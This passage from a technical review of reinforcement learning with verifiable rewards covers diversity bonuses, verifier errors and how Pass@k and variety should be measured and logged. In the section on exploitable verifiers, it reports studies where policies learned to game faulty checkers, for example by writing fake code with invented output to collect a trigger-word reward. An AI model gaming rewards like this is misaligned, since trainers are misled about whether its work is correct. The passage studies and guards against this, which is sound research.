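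$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V(1-V)\left[\frac{J}{\sigma} + (1-f_{\text{reject}})\,\bar b_{\text{correct}} - f_{\text{accept}}\,\bar b_{\text{incorrect}}\right].$$

Here $V$ is the true pass rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks. The two $\bar b$ terms are the average bonuses that correct and incorrect responses would get if the verifier accepted them. The last term is the bonus that goes to incorrect responses, so false acceptances now do harm in a second way.

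For random errors, the leak is usually small. The language-model verifier in the table of error rates has $J=0.50$, which makes the first term at least 1.00. With bonuses of 0.2 for correct responses and 0.6 for incorrect ones, the other two terms together subtract only 0.03. The leak matters near the threshold where learning reverses. When the pass rate is one half and the two error rates are equal, these bonuses lower that threshold from an error rate of 50% to 46%.

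### How judge noise changes the sign of an advantage

With binary marks, plain GRPO gives a response's advantage the wrong sign exactly when the verifier gives the response the wrong mark. With graded scores, even a small error by the judge can flip the sign if the response's score is close to the group's average.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. They assume that each score contains an independent, normally distributed error. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean,

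$$\text{chance of a wrong sign} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{G\,S}{G-1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $S$, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. In a group of eight, the sign is wrong 22% of the time at a ratio of 0.5, 14% at 1, 7% at 2 and 2% at 4. Responses closer to the mean get the wrong sign more often.

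In Zheng and colleagues' study of travel plans for groups, real judges made errors that weren't independent. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10, although that judge always gave identical text the same score. A gate that gives a bonus to any response with a positive advantage, as Weng and colleagues' method does for short responses, would be subject to the same errors. At a ratio of 1, a response one standard deviation below average would receive the bonus 14% of the time.

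### Errors that a policy can learn to repeat

Random errors partly average out, but the policy earns reward every time it uses a loophole. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such loopholes into an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", one model mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under the exact checker. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write fake code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Systematic false rejections only delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

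Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common a trigger is at the start and whether responses containing it tend to be right. Triggers that go with wrong answers lead to collapse if they are common, but usually fade if they are rare, because training reinforces correct responses that don't contain them. A bonus for rarity could preserve these rare, harmful triggers long enough for the policy to learn them. But the bonus would shrink once the trigger became common, and correct responses would then be the rare ones. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

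The effect of a loophole also depends on how many prompts it works on. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one chosen wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. After training, they held 2.5% if each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16% if the same one worked on all of them, though individual runs in the second case ranged from 2% to 56%. Training on problems that reject a wrong answer lowers its probability, and because the problems share parameters, its probability also falls on the problem that accepts it. A gated bonus strengthens only the updates that raise a wrong answer's probability, because rejected responses don't get the bonus.

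Naturally occurring loopholes can be much milder. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred extra ones to compute the reward. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems was only 0.2 points lower than with the extra tests. The rate of false acceptances didn't grow over 400 steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the tests. However, in the largest category of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so a novelty bonus based on wording might have rewarded many of them.

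### Can a trainer tell which novel responses are valid?

Confidence, entropy and novelty can't by themselves show which accepted responses are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a trainer who has every prompt, response, mark, probability and gradient from training, but no other information about correctness. They prove that no rule based on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. For any such rule, swapping which accepted responses are correct would change nothing the trainer observes. The result rules out only a guarantee, so a rule of thumb may still work on a particular task.

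Extra checks on a sample of accepted responses overcome this limit. Before training, Zhang sampled only 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to be those where training later rewarded more false acceptances (a rank correlation of 0.80). A trainer could withhold the diversity bonus only on tasks with high counts.

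### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine a diversity bonus with a deliberately faulty or exploitable verifier. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes none. Plesner and colleagues mention what may be the closest work, a two-stage, entropy-based method that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, but that method is meant to make training tolerate noisy rewards.

A direct test would need a task, such as the number puzzle Countdown, that has several valid methods and an exact checker. The trainer would run plain GRPO and GRPO with a gated novelty bonus, running each method separately with the exact checker and a faulty copy. The faulty copy should accept responses containing a pattern that is rare at first and usually appears in wrong answers, since plain GRPO tends to suppress such patterns. Another pair of runs should randomly shuffle the bonuses among the accepted responses,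 to separate the effect of rewarding novelty from the effect of larger advantages.

The exact checker would score every run, and the trainer would record how much of the bonus went to incorrect responses. If the pattern spread only in runs with both the faulty checker and the unshuffled bonus, the novelty bonus would be the cause. Zhang's two sets of tests would allow the same comparison with naturally occurring errors.

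## How can one tell whether a method has widened the range of correct answers?

Papers on diversity collapse usually report Pass@k at a large $k$ and treat a gain as a sign of more varied solutions. But on a single problem, Pass@k depends only on the chance $p$ that one response is correct:

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a benchmark's expected score as the average of this quantity over its problems. The formula doesn't depend on how the correct responses divide among methods, so Pass@8 on the geometry problem doesn't fall as the coordinate solution takes over.

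### Pass@k can rise without any new method

Suppose a policy always uses coordinates to attack a problem, and algebra errors make 99 out of 100 attempts fail. If training reduces these errors enough that 5% of attempts succeed, Pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%, even though every correct solution still uses coordinates.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* describes a likely case from real training. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to solve logic puzzles, first by imitation and then through GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the probability ratio to whole responses. The GSPO stage raised the model's Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult math problems, from 23% to 29%. The model's longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking grew from 3.2 steps to 6.6, while it proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often.

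The researchers also compared correct responses from before and after this stage. In the two pairs they print, the responses make essentially the same substitution and reach the same kind of quadratic, though the later one checks its work more. They chose pairs with matching opening steps, from problems that both models could solve. The pairs therefore don't rule out new methods on the newly solved problems, but the rise in Pass@32 isn't evidence of new methods either.

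*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) argues from Pass@k alone that consistent gains from $k=1$ to $k=16$ indicate a broader set of reasoning strategies, but fewer careless mistakes would produce the same pattern.

At large $k$, a high Pass@k can come from lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that Pass@k approaches 100% as $k$ grows on any problem where the chance of a correct answer isn't zero. If the answer is a single digit and the policy guesses at random, Pass@32 is 97%.

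Pass@k does capture how success is spread across problems. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves the same half of the problems. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a Pass@8 of 99.6% and the second 50%. But the overall score can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being so. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model no longer does.

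### Equal Pass@k with different variety

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with two methods, running each three times. The first was GRPO. The second was to sample eight responses per problem and train the model to imitate the shortest correct one.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Change in token entropy | Variety of wording, correct responses only |
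|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% | −0.055 | 0.436 |
| Imitation | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% | +0.028 | 0.512 |

The last column is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. Pass@8 and Pass@32 can't distinguish the two methods, even though entropy moved in opposite directions in every run and GRPO's correct solutions were more repetitive. Pass@1 does distinguish them, and it is higher for GRPO, the method with less variety.

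The same experiment shows how wrong answers can inflate a diversity score. The number of different final answers per problem fell by 1.30 under GRPO and rose by 0.56 under imitation. Each problem has only one right answer, so any additional answers must be wrong, and GRPO made fewer mistakes. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong responses, the gap in variety shrank to 2–3%.

Comparing two trained models can also make a loss look like a gain. On 100 of the harder MATH-500 problems, GRPO beat imitation with one or two attempts, but the untrained model scored higher than both at every $k$. (Its lead over GRPO was within the margin of error.)

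### Entropy and variety of wording

A position where the policy is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as one where it is equally likely to choose coordinates or triangles. Average entropy therefore rises with useful alternatives, synonyms and noise.

Entropy is a poor guide to performance. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy in models they had trained only on mathematics. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. The sign can also depend on the performance measure, as on the instruction-following benchmark, where entropy's correlation with Pass@64 was −0.32.

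Entropy tracks variety of wording. In an earlier version of their paper, Jin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.87 between entropy and *n-gram diversity*, the share of short word sequences that are distinct. But n-gram diversity covers all responses, right or wrong, and a policy can raise it by rephrasing one solution. It also depends on length, so Rath and colleagues cut every correct response to 157 words, which left a gap of 14% between their two methods.

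Synonyms should affect embedding scores less, but two responses with distant embeddings may still use the same mathematics, and two with close embeddings may use different mathematics.

### Counting distinct solutions

The most direct way to tell is to count the different correct solutions, which requires a rule for when two solutions differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark built around tasks where a program can apply such a rule. In graph colouring, two solutions differ if the colourings differ. In Countdown, they differ if the calculations still differ after the program puts them in a standard form.

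Counts have a flaw of their own, because a more accurate policy produces more correct responses and so has more chances to show a second method. If a share $P$ of responses is correct and method $c$ accounts for a share $q_c$ of those, the expected number of distinct correct methods in $k$ responses is

$$\sum_c \big[1-(1-Pq_c)^k\big].$$

They propose a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, the chance that two correct responses use different methods:

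$$1-\sum_c q_c^2.$$

Two hypothetical policies for the geometry problem show the difference.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 10% | 80% |
| Split between coordinates and triangles | 50 : 50 | 90 : 10 |
| Pass@8 | 57% | 100% |
| Distinct correct methods in 8 responses | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| Chance that two correct responses differ | 50% | 18% |

Policy B distributes its responses far less evenly across methods, yet eight responses from it contain more methods. A report should include both evenness and the number of methods found in eight responses, because B is the better choice for someone who wants to see both solutions but is worrying for someone studying collapse.

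The pairwise measure also changes little when a rare method disappears. If two methods account for 49.5% of correct responses each and a third for 1%, the chance that two correct responses use different methods is 51%. Eliminating the third method lowers it only to 50%. Listing the methods that no longer appear would reveal the loss.

Using the pairwise measure, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested three algorithms on five kinds of task with Qwen2.5-3B, with five runs for each combination. They found that training reduced variety in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Larger models can also produce little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of pairs of responses to the same graph were identical colourings.

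### How uncertain is Pass@32 on 30 problems?

With exactly 32 responses per problem, Pass@32 is the share of problems solved at least once. A problem solved once by luck therefore counts as much as one solved in all 32 responses, and each problem on an AIME test is worth 3.3 points.

Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves another 10, and solves each of the remaining 10 in 2% of attempts. Each of those last 10 has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The expected score is 49%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points from sampling alone. If someone tests this model twice, the two scores will differ by two or more problems about half the time.

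Hu and colleagues report that DIVER's Pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 6.7 points above that of an entropy-based method, and they take this as evidence of wider exploration. But 6.7 points is a difference of two problems, which could be noise. ProGRPO's lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 was eight problems, which is much too large to be this kind of noise.

Drawing 256 responses per problem and applying the unbiased estimator would reduce the standard deviation in the example to about 1.6 points, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of problems. If a model solves 15 of 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from 33% to 67%.

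Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, but still requires a large test. If the models disagree on a quarter of the problems, the test needs about 400 problems for a five-point gap to equal two standard errors.

Training also adds randomness, which more testing can't remove. In the earlier version of their paper, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of 1,246 problems, one chosen at random and the other from clusters of similar problems. Average accuracy on AIME 2025 was almost equal (14.7% for the random set and 14.0% for the clustered set), but pass@64 was 56.7% for the random set and 36.7% for the clustered set, a gap of six problems. With four other sizes of training set, the random selection led by only one or two problems, so most of the six-problem gap is probably chance, though a paper with one run per method could easily have reported it as a real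 difference.

### Comparisons by other groups

A method's inventors usually run the experiments that support it, and they know best how to tune it. Tests by other groups are therefore valuable, even though most of those groups are promoting their own methods.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* compares several diversity terms in a small pilot. The researchers trained on two kinds of puzzle, with responses of up to 12,000 tokens, and tested on OlymMATH-Hard. The "entropy advantage" is modelled on Cheng and colleagues' term.

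| Diversity term | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy advantage, with KL penalty | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Entropy advantage, without KL penalty | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Entropy bonus in the loss | 12.4% | 28.0% |
| Novelty bonus for correct responses | 13.1% | 28.0% |

Both versions of the entropy advantage scored below the model's 23.0% before reinforcement learning. The entropy bonus and the novelty bonus tied, but the entropy bonus run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty bonus run stayed stable through step 20. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, which favors unstable runs. The pilot had no plain GSPO run, so it can't show that either bonus was better than none.

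The researchers then trained with the novelty bonus at full scale and got a Pass@32 of 36%, compared with 29% for plain GSPO. The bonus run solved 16 problems that the plain run didn't, and the plain run solved 9 that the bonus run didn't. If each of those 25 problems were equally likely to favour either run, a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time. The bonus run also succeeded in only 24 of its 512 attempts at the 16 problems. The bonus may well help, but one run of each kind on 100 problems isn't enough to show that it does.

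Jin and colleagues tested the entropy advantage of Cheng and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 45.5%, and Pass@64 fell from 71.3% to 71.0%. The collapse in the puzzle pilot may therefore be due more to GSPO or the settings than to the entropy advantage itself.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie compared a wider range of methods in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026). They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 MATH problems, with groups of eight responses, and tested them on six benchmarks. Their method, TAR, stores varied correct responses from the untrained model and trains the model to imitate them whenever training has made them less likely. The table includes two gated methods described earlier, the unlikeliness reward and Yao and colleagues' entropy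 term for correct responses. Its last two columns cover only correct responses to MATH-500 problems.

| Training | 0.5B, Pass@1 / Pass@8 | 1.5B, Pass@1 / Pass@8 | 1.5B, variety of equations | 1.5B, variety of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% / 44.2% | 36.7% / 59.9% | 0.390 | 0.056 |
| GRPO | 24.8% / 45.4% | 37.9% / 60.2% | 0.316 | 0.033 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 16.4% / 40.9% | 23.8% / 56.5% | 0.225 | 0.080 |
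| Entropy term, correct responses only | 5.3% / 18.9% | 38.5% / 59.1% | 0.402 | 0.047 |
| TAR | 24.9% / 46.9% | 41.2% / 61.1% | 0.349 | 0.043 |

The two measures give opposite results for the unlikeliness reward. Its correct solutions were less varied than GRPO's when measured by the share of distinct equations, but more than twice as varied when measured by embeddings. A paper that reported only one measure could have supported either conclusion, depending on which it used.

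High variety also occurred alongside very low accuracy. On the smaller model, the entropy term raised entropy and reduced accuracy to 5.3%, while 99% of the equations in the model's correct MATH-500 solutions were distinct. Restricting the score to correct responses didn't reveal this failure, partly because the score covers only problems with at least two correct responses, and those problems differ from model to model. A fair comparison would use a fixed set of problems that every model solves at least twice.

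The two gated methods did poorly in these results, but a lack of tuning may explain much of that. The researchers mostly used each method's published settings. They set the unlikeliness reward's coefficient to 0.25, although Gai and colleagues had seen training collapse at lower values. The entropy term's coefficient of 0.01 worked on the larger model but ruined the smaller one. The comparison shows that published settings don't transfer reliably, but it doesn't show how well the methods perform when tuned.

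TAR's lead at Pass@8 is fragile because the average gives all six benchmarks equal weight, and one of them, AMC 2023, has only 40 problems. Three of those problems account for 1.25 points of TAR's 1.5-point lead over GRPO on the smaller model, and two account for nearly all of its lead on the larger one.

The comparison by d'Aliberti and colleagues has a stronger design, with five runs per method and an exact count of solutions. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they compared eight alternatives with their method, which stores one example of each correct solution found during training and rehearses them all equally. Their method raised Pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions. The alternatives, including Lochab and colleagues' method, helped on some tasks and not on others. However, rehearsal adds a training update, so the methods didn't receive equal amounts of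 training.

None of these four comparisons included ProGRPO. All but the puzzle study relied mainly or entirely on Qwen models, as did ProGRPO's own experiments. This reliance is a limitation because Park and colleagues found that GRPO lowered Pass@64 sharply on a Llama model but raised it on two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues also worry that Qwen2.5 may have seen some benchmark problems before training (contamination). If so, a diversity term could appear to help because it preserves memorised solutions.

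A fair comparison would give plain GRPO and the new method the same number of tuning runs, and would choose settings for both on problems that don't appear in the final test. On AIME 2024, a longer GRPO run by another group scored higher than ProGRPO did on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### What to log during training

The advantages the trainer already computes show whether a shaping term rewarded errors during training, which benchmark scores can't show. For each incorrect response in a mixed group, the *penalty kept* is the shaped advantage divided by the GRPO advantage, $\tilde A_i/A_i$. It is 1 if the term left the penalty unchanged, 0.5 if the term halved it, and negative if the term turned it into a reward.

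An average over all incorrect responses can hide an error that is rewarded. In the earlier group with one correct response, six confident errors and one unconfident error, ProGRPO's term at $\alpha = 1$ turns the unconfident error's penalty into a reward. The incorrect responses still keep 94% of their penalty on average, because the other six penalties grow slightly. The log should therefore also include the share of incorrect responses with a positive shaped advantage. It should include the share whose shaped advantage is above the group's average as well, to catch errors that training favours even though their advantage is negative.

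All these figures should be broken down by $K/G$, the fraction of responses in the group that are correct. Flips on errors are most likely when only one response is correct, and such groups become rarer as the policy improves. The overall share of flips can therefore fall during training even if the added term is as harmful on hard prompts as before. Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect should be reported separately, because any signal there comes from the added term.

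The size of the term relative to the advantage shows how much influence the term has, but an average over all responses can also hide a larger influence on the incorrect ones. In the group above, the term averages 17% of the size of the advantages over all eight responses, but 28% over the incorrect ones.

At regular intervals, the trainer should also test the policy on held-out problems and record accuracy, response length, Pass@k, which problems the policy has started or stopped solving since training began, and the variety of correct responses. The best measure of variety is the number of different strategies, where a program or a careful judge can count them. The table lists the patterns that would point to each kind of failure.

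| Failure | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| The term rewards errors | Incorrect responses have positive shaped advantages at low $K/G$, and accuracy on hard prompts stalls |
| The term weakens penalties too much | No signs flip, but the penalty kept is low at low $K/G$, and the same wrong answers keep returning |
| The term overwhelms correctness | Its relative size approaches 1, correct responses get negative advantages at high $K/G$, and accuracy on easy prompts falls |
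| The policy produces noise | Entropy and variety over all responses rise, while accuracy falls and correct responses use no new strategies |
| The policy pads its responses | Length and novelty scores rise together, and the gain in variety disappears when all responses are cut to equal length |
| Diversity collapse continues | Accuracy rises while the variety of correct responses falls and the list of lost problems grows |
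| The policy only executes better | Pass@k rises, but the count of strategies among correct responses stays the same |
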